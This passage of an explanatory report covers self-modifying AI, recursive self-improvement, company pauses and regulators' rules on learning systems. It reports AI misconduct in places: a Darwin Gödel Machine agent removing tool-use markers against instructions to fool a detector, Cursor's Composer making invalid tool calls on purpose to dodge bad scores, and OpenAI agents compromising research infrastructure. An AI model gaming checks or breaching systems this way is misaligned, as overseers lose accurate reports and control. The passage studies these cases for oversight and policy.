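# Company restraint, legal prohibitions and moratoriums on self-modifying AI

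## What self-modifying AI is, and what counts as withholding it

Self-modifying AI is AI that changes its own weights, code or tools, or that helps to make the model that will replace it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input, so a model with new weights is in practice a new model. Most chatbots on the market have fixed weights, which don't change in response to what users type and stay the same until the developer releases another version. But inside the companies that develop these chatbots, AI models now write much of the code that goes into their successors. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

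Companies and regulators sometimes withhold self-modification even where engineers could build it. A company can decide by itself not to train, use or sell a system. In a pause, one or more developers stop a named activity for a time. A moratorium stops a whole field for a time, by agreement or by law. To judge any of these steps, one has to know exactly what the company or regulator is withholding, since a system may lack the ability to modify itself only because nobody knows how to build that ability or wants to pay for it.

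### Three kinds of self-modification

A released system can update its own weights from experience. Recommendation engines have done so for years. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described Monolith, a system that turns users' clicks into training examples and sends the updated weights to the live service within minutes. Released language models seldom learn this way, but a 2025 research prototype called SEAL has a language model generate its own training material and train on it.

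An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a command line, working through a task over many steps. Its behaviour depends on its weights and on the software around them, which consists of its instructions (the prompt), the programs it can call and the code that ties these together. An agent can rewrite this software because it is stored in ordinary files. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, another research system from 2025, a coding agent edits its own program and keeps versions that do well on programming tests, while the underlying model's weights don't change.

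A model can also help to build its successor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a small-scale version of this work. With every release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has and does not carry over to real training runs, so the comparison between models is more informative than the multiple itself. Claude's own weights do not change in this exercise, and the "self" in self-improvement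 refers to a line of models, each helping to build the next.

The point at which a human could intervene depends on the kind of self-modification. A system that keeps learning while in use drifts away from the version its developer tested. When an agent edits its own code, a reviewer can compare the new version with the old one line by line. When a model helps build its successor, the work happens inside a company, often long before outsiders see the result, so a rule on released products would not cover it. An article in the National Law Review proposes that firms require documented human approval before they let a model modify itself or build its successor. It is easy to see when to require approval if an agent wants to change one file, but much less clear if a model has contributed thousands of small, mostly routine changes to the next model.

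### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to the Gödel machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people could, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage and rejects the inference. A machine that designs better machines does not cause an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if progress comes to depend on something the machine cannot supply, such as more computing power.

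Good did not explain how a machine would determine whether a redesign was an improvement. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, gave a mathematical answer called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine holds a formal description of its hardware, its program and its goal. Part of the program searches for proofs, and the machine replaces a piece of its code only when it finds a proof that doing so now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The piece it replaces may be the proof searcher itself. The design is hard to use in practice because useful proofs of this kind are very hard to find for large programs, let alone for neural networks with billions of weights. Present-day systems rely on test scores instead, and a change can raise a test score without being an improvement.

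The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now covers both Good's machine, which designs another machine, and Schmidhuber's, which rewrites itself. Cunningham and colleagues say the phrase's origin is unclear, but they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with popularizing it in work from 2001 and 2008.

### Why RSI has no obvious starting line

In current policy debates, RSI mostly means successor-building, which comes in degrees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to put "speed limits" on it, and set out the principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his description of the range. At one end Amodei places things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient or to write code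 that filters data. At the other end he places models that build their successors, which build theirs in turn, without human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI", says AI is not yet capable of it but may be soon, and thinks no company should do it.

Most of what companies do lies in between. Anthropic divides its history into stages: people writing everything by hand until 2023, then chatbots that supplied short snippets for people to paste in, then agents that edited whole files, and now agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The tasks got longer and people checked fewer of the steps, but the company never switched on a new kind of activity.

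A law or company policy therefore has to draw a line somewhere along a continuum, and neither end is a good place for it. A ban on AI that contributes to its own improvement would cover the data filters. Cunningham and colleagues note that under the loosest definitions in circulation, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify. A ban on full RSI alone may come too late. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company's argument overlooks that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. If that is right, much of the danger could arrive while people are still formally in charge.

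It is hard to define what counts as being formally in charge. Amodei's description of the far end mentions human understanding as well as human intervention, but a person who approves every change without understanding it still intervenes. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck in its own work, and reviewers under that kind of pressure tend to start approving changes without checking them properly. An inspector could count approvals fairly easily but would struggle to measure how well reviewers understood the changes.

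*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats RSI as a property of the whole research operation, including its people and computers, rather than of a single agent. It models RSI using three main quantities: the gain in research productivity from a more capable AI model, the rate at which further improvements become harder to find, and the delay before an improvement in capability speeds up research. On this view, a test of the AI model alone would be incomplete, because the same model could drive a strong loop in a company with abundant computing power and a weak one elsewhere.

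### How far companies have automated AI research

Nearly every figure on this question comes from the companies themselves. The best known is from Anthropic, which reported that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

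Anthropic's evidence that its models can decide what to try is weaker than its evidence that they can write code. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This second result deserves at least as much weight as the first, and it fits the company's statement that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

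*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published by Engadget in September, reports a newer figure meant to capture who directs the work. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. "Leads" here means that Claude did the work under human supervision, so the 26% is not a share of research that runs without people. The steep rise is striking, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily because the measure is new and uses AI ratings.

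OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had still been below that of the people. Running time measures effort rather than results, and OpenAI's other data point to the agents' limits. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers also ran more experiments, but the company's computing power had grown too, so one cannot credit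 the agents with the whole increase.

Outsiders have questioned what such numbers mean and why companies publish them. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a rising share of AI-written code shows a helpful technology, not "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Nolan (2026) pointed out in Fortune that Anthropic released its June figures a week after filing confidentially to go public, when a story of rapid progress was worth money (*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). These are reasons to want independent measurements, though neither shows that the figures are wrong. The closest so far is METR's finding that in November Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as reported by ETV Bharat (*Anthropic Is Rapidly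 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Faster research is one thing and a loop that feeds itself is another. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers whose lead author works at METR, address the latter. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute (the computing power that goes into training), stay constant. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which *A* improves and *C* the capabilities of AI models. An elasticity, written ε, gives the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In their baseline model the acceleration sustains itself if

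ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The term on the left represents whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product measures the strength of the feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms faster. When the sum is below 1, growth slows unless somebody adds people or compute. When it is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential, and when it is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising. As an invented example, if the left-hand term is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, then a 1% gain in capability would have to speed up discovery by more than 1.2% for the sum to exceed 1.

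Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. By this reckoning the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon. Even then, shortages of data, compute for experiments or human judgement could weaken the loop again.

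The calculation is only partly independent of the companies. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which people tend to overestimate. If they did so here, the real return is lower and further from the threshold. The return is still a more useful measure than the share of merged code, because it has a threshold at which one should start to worry.

### A test for deliberate withholding

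An organisation deliberately withholds a form of self-modification if three things are true:

1. The ability is feasible. Someone has built it, or could build it with known methods.
2. The organisation decided not to build, use or release it.
3. The reason was not merely technical or financial.

Under the feasibility condition, a company that promises today never to pursue full RSI is not yet withholding anything, because no AI system can do it. The promise may be valuable, but it is a commitment about the future, and its strength will become clear only when keeping it means giving something up.

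The condition about reasons is the hardest to apply because companies can have mixed motives. When Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in spring 2026, it declined to release it publicly, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Sceptics told Scientific American that they saw the company's startling announcements as business strategy. Both accounts could be true, which is why the condition includes the word "merely". Evidence of forgone profit helps, because a company that gives up something it could profitably use has a reason beyond engineering and, at least, short-term profit.

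Anthropic's 14-day rule is a clear case of withholding. For 14 days after training a new frontier model (one that advances the highest level of capability yet reached), the company will not use it in research on improving later models. Claude models already do such research, so the ability is feasible. The decision is public and has a date, 30 November 2026. No fault in the model prompted it, and the wait deprives the company's researchers of their best tool. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that the rule's purpose is to limit how fast AI systems can build more capable versions. In the terms of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, it lengthens the delay in the loop. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short, but a short restraint still counts as withholding.

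OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is a more doubtful case. On 20 July, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. The work was plainly feasible and the company plainly chose to stop it, but its reason is harder to classify. OpenAI cites safety, though it was also repairing a compromised system, which any firm would do whatever it thought about self-improving AI.

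It is also unclear how much OpenAI held back. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model, because of early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The other models had the larger share to begin with, so OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for about 85% of the drop. Total computing in the training work it analysed hardly changed. OpenAI restrained one class of models, at least partly for safety reasons, but it did not stop using AI to improve AI, so the episode probably does not count as withholding self-modification.

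## Why released models do not keep training themselves

Most released chatbots run on frozen models, whose weights are fixed, and this looks like the most widespread restriction on self-modification in use today. It may or may not be deliberate, depending on whether developers could let these models keep training and why they don't.

### What happens when a user types a message

When a user sends a message to a frozen model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the same weights until the answer is complete. If the user then corrects a mistake, the correction becomes part of the text that the model processes for its next answer. This text is the model's context, and a model can adapt to it quite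 well within one conversation. But the next conversation starts with a fresh context and the same weights that produced the mistake.

The correction may reach the model's weights later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A developer collects feedback, trains a new version on it, and tests that version before releasing it. Providers do this centrally, every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

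The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot whose weights change after each conversation. When a user rejects one of CodeBot's suggestions, the system uses the rejection as a training signal and adjusts the weights to make such a suggestion less likely. The next user, who may have wanted exactly that suggestion, gets the altered model.

Memory features change stored text, not the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is drawing on chat information in a separate database, which it can consult like an attached file. A developer can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

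Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs automated tests on the result before release. In a comparison on live users, the code edits that people kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer is still frozen between versions, and Cursor's training system does the updating, so this is the usual sequence of training followed by release, done much faster.

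### Tay

The best-known attempt to let a chatbot learn from the public is Tay, an experimental bot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model, according to Harvard D3 Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist slurs, and Microsoft took it offline. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised on 25 March.

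Microsoft's chatbot Tay is good evidence that strangers will attack a system that takes in their words, but it reveals little about the risks of updating weights in particular. The account began by parroting other users and ended up generating offensive tweets of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Parroting requires no learning, so a frozen program that echoes its users would have posted the same slurs. The tweets that Tay composed itself are better evidence of learning, though a bot can also pick up abuse from the current conversation without any change to its weights. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which fits either explanation.

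### Two research systems that modify themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much an agent can change while the model inside it stays frozen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and view or overwrite files. They then ran this loop 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
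2. The parent analyses logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the best one scored 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added features such as editing a file by line, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. These features also helped when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the loop had never used. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon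 tapered off, which suggests that the self-modification mattered. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The researchers left retraining the model itself for future work, partly because of the computing power it would take.

The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that limited their effect on the host computer, with strict time limits and limited network access. They could change only their own Python code, and the archive kept a record of every version. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour, but one agent gamed its objective in a side experiment, which aimed to stop the underlying model from claiming to have used tools that it had not used. The researchers had the agent's code log special markers whenever it really used a tool, and checked whether the model was imitating those markers in its ordinary text. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications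 because it had removed the markers, against instructions. The detector therefore found nothing, although the underlying problem remained. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. The sandbox could not have prevented the cheating, since the agent edited only code it was allowed to edit.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents modify the outer loop, which selects parents and maintains the archive. Later projects let the system change more of itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

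Unlike these agents, SEAL changes a model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a small open model a passage of text and asked it to list the passage's implications. To take an invented example, from a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might write that construction began around 1924. A training program then updates the model's weights using these notes and tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The model writes several sets of notes for each passage, and the researchers train it further on the set that led to the best answers, so it gets better at writing notes it can learn from.

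Before any training on the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the raw passage raised its score only to 33.5%, while training on its own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice in writing notes, the model scored 47.0%, slightly more than it did with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a stream of passages, updating the model after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined as the edits accumulated, although it never collapsed completely. Researchers call this decline catastrophic forgetting. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new passage disturbs what they held before. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each proposed edit for such damage and rejects or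 scales down the harmful ones. SEAL also needs a matching set of questions and answers for every passage, which limits its use in a product because ordinary conversations do not supply one.

### Continual learning in 2026

SEAL attempts continual learning, which means adding new knowledge over time without losing the old. Google's Titans design attempts this with a small memory module that updates its own weights during use while the large core model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning method, from November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the Nested Learning results do not resolve the problem of forgetting. Forgetting was still an active research problem in 2026. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual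 Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares forgetting across twenty current models and proposes a way to reduce it, which other groups would need to test.

A more surprising result appeared in November 2026. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its graded answers on maths problems and to a limited number of test runs. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to diagnose its own failures and write code that changed the numbers directly. One tool that they supplied replaces a matrix of weights *W* with

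*W* − α*uu*ᵀ*W*,

where *u* is a direction in the model's internal activity and α is a fraction. This weakens whatever the matrix contributes in that direction and leaves the rest alone. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen from 57.2% to 63.8%.

In five of the first eight sessions of this kind, however, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models from the same family did far worse, and one with 9 billion weights cut its own score from 47.5% to zero. At least part of the 27-billion-weight model's gain also seems to come from repairing a single fault. The original sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of space, and the edited model ran out of space less often. Each session started again from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues have shown that a model can make a useful change to its own weights in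 a laboratory, but not that a product can learn this way from millions of users.

### Which reasons for freezing would last

Of the reasons released models do not keep training themselves, forgetting is the one that research could remove most completely. New learning can overwrite a model's training to refuse harmful requests as well as its factual knowledge, because both are stored in the same weights. Cost is also largely a technical problem. Retraining a large model on all its old data plus the new is slow and expensive, but developers can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of a short phone video. Adapters handle large changes in skill poorly, so cost is still a reason to avoid ambitious updates, but only a weak reason to avoid updates altogether.

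Poisoned data is only partly a technical problem. A developer might learn to filter out coordinated attacks like the one on Tay, but honest users can also shift a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who respond to a refusal by saying they are security professionals. Many are telling the truth, so a model that learns from user satisfaction would gradually refuse such users less often, including those who are lying. A filter for malicious conversations would miss this because the model would be learning from honest ones.

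Composer developed a fault even though its users meant no harm. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. If a system updated itself with no check before release, customers would probably be the first to notice such a fault.

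Testing would remain a problem even if learning worked perfectly. If a model keeps learning after it is tested, the test report describes a version that no longer exists. Cursor tests every version, which is workable for automated checks of coding quality, but it is hard to see how experts could carefully test several times a day whether a model would help with biological weapons. If the test conversations fed into the updates, the model might only get better at passing tests. The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it must be retested, but acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

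Liability would remain a problem for a similar reason. When a continually learning model causes harm, the fault may lie in its original training, what it learned from users, or both, and nobody may have approved the version that caused the harm. Regulators of adaptive medical devices already face this problem. Business customers worry more simply that a model's behavior will change. As Goodhart puts it, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

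The laboratories themselves say little about restraint. In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says the laboratories are betting that they can do without it, because a long enough context could hold months of experience. They all describe a problem to solve or avoid, and none of them claims that their company is withholding a working system.

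Developers therefore keep released models frozen mostly because continual learning is not yet feasible, rather than as deliberate restraint. No developer has shown a frontier model that can learn from every conversation and keep both its abilities and its safety training. However, Cursor already retrains more frequently on live users, and larger developers could presumably do the same for some products. They may hold back because of concerns about safety, reliability or customers' data, but their public statements don't make clear which. If researchers solve forgetting, keeping weights fixed will become much more of a choice. A company that still does so will be giving up a product that many users want, mainly for reasons that better engineering does not remove.

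## Rules on self-changing systems in medicine, aviation, EU law and weapons

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and other high-risk products had to consider self-modification before it became an issue for frontier models. A regulator can forbid a system to change itself, approve certain changes in advance, or treat the changed system as a new one and examine it again. The US medical regulator has developed advance approval in the most detail, and the EU's AI Act includes a similar idea. Aviation authorities have excluded systems that learn in service from their guidance, and states have not agreed on any specific rule for weapons that do so.

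### How the FDA approves changes in advance

In the US, an AI medical device generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Regulators call a device's algorithm locked if it stays the same until the manufacturer updates it, and adaptive if it keeps changing as it handles new patients. A manufacturer must generally file a new application when a change affects what the device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits locked algorithms, but a device that learned from every patient could need a new application every day.

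In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a specific legal basis in December 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes when it applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. The agency explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

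1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should lead to. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
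3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all of which must stay within the device's intended use. FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar that the guidance is not binding and plans are optional. But a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will probably have to file a new application.

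The FDA's reviewers assess a plan for changes before any of them exist, and nobody at the agency has to review a planned change before it reaches patients. The reviewers approve a procedure, so patients' safety depends on how good its tests are.

### An X-ray reader that retrains on hospital data

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes and moves images that probably show a misplaced tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer wants to raise the software's sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it catches, by retraining it on new images, and to make it work with more models of X-ray machine. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the plan promises to raise sensitivity from 85% to 90%.

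The manufacturer collects new X-rays and has experts locate the tube in each one. It sets some images aside for testing and keeps them away from the people and programs doing the training. After retraining, it compares the new model with the previous version and with the device the FDA originally authorised. The comparison with the original device guards against gradual decline, because a series of small losses could each pass a comparison with the previous version. If the model reaches 90% with the statistical confidence the plan requires, and does equally well on the new machines, the manufacturer updates the label, informs users and releases the model. If the model falls short for reasons in the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and drops the change.

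In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer uses the same images to teach the software to recognise a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The new function is as accurate as the old one but still needs a new application because the plan did not mention it. Departing from the method in the protocol can also require a new application. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes the planned change but has to apply again because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

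A third example is closer to the concerns about frontier models. Monitoring software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining the software, the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, and the FDA requires a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. However, the case reaches the FDA because the manufacturer wants to claim the ability. The example does not cover a manufacturer that discovers a new ability and does not disclose it.

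*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The manufacturer retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer had to show that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, so the manufacturer followed the same sequence of training, testing and release as chatbot developers, except that a regulator had agreed to the tests beforehand.

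### Whether any authorised device learns continuously

The law does not prohibit a device that retrains itself. The FDA's guidance expressly covers changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning. The agency suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates may change and urges them to discuss such plans with it before applying.

The FDA has probably not authorised such a device yet. When the agency published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were locked. *AEGIS*, which counts more than 1,500 authorised devices as of June 2026, calls them "generally locked" but names no exception, and the FDA's own examples are all hypothetical. The agency also does not seem to have authorised any device built on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled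 Devices*. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to a generative AI product, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The designation brings closer attention from the agency during review but is not permission to sell.

The X-ray example suggests one reason for the lack of continuously learning devices: someone has to supply the correct answers for retraining. If the software took them from radiologists' routine reports, and the radiologists had come to rely on its flags, it would learn partly from its own mistakes. Fresh expert readings would avoid this, but then the updates would no longer be fully automatic.

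Manufacturers have made little use of even ordinary plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports that 72% of authorised plans included all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts described above and a plan for notifying users. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning" or for replacing the model at will.

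China's medical regulator, the NMPA, forbids learning in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that a device's algorithm must be locked so that the same input always gives the same result. Manufacturers can still update a device through the NMPA's procedure for software changes. A change to the algorithm itself normally counts as major and needs NMPA review. Retraining on new data counts as major if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. On this wording, even a clear improvement needs review, whereas in the US a manufacturer may have a plan that allows it to release one.

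A locked model can also become less accurate over time, as hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients changes. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture this gradual decline, because no one has to report it. A regulator that forbids self-modification therefore still has to check how well the system is working years later.

### Aviation: learned and learning systems

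The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation once its training is finished, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken its original safety profile.

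The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also limits its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* to systems that developers train before use. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, and it offers no method for approving a system that continues to learn in service.

Both positions follow from how certification works. An aviation authority approves a particular design after the manufacturer shows that it meets the safety requirements. With conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. The evidence must therefore come largely from the training data and from tests of the finished model. Those tests go out of date if the weights change in service. The same would be true of a chatbot,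 but an airliner needs approval before it carries passengers.

Learning in service would also make aircraft of the same type differ from one another. For example, two aircraft might have a camera system that recognises runways and learns from every landing, with one flying mostly to snowy mountain airports and the other to the coast. After a year their models would differ, so engineers could no longer learn much about one from a fault in the other. Aviation safety relies heavily on applying the lessons of one incident to every aircraft of the type. The FDA will consider plans under which devices adapt differently in different hospitals, but it expects the manufacturer to explain which local conditions justify this.

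An FAA presentation (2024) lists the distinction between learned and learning AI among the roadmap's guiding principles, next to the instruction "Do NOT personify AI". The FAA holds the designer and the developer responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself". A manufacturer would therefore be responsible for changes a system made to itself, even if nobody at the company had chosen them, which is a good reason not to let the system make such changes.

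A roadmap and a concept paper are weaker than a legal ban, and neither agency permanently rules out systems that keep learning in service. But manufacturers have no accepted way to show that such a system is safe, so the practical effect is probably close to a ban for now. A manufacturer can still retrain a system on the ground and install the new version, which the authority then reviews as a change to an approved design.

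### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more permissive about learning. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan, or serve as safety components in regulated products. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

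A hypothetical credit-scoring system retrains every week on new repayment records. Its provider writes in the documentation that the weights will change weekly and that error rates for different groups of borrowers must stay within stated limits. Updates within those limits need no new assessment. Offering the system to landlords for choosing tenants would be a change of purpose, which the documentation does not cover.

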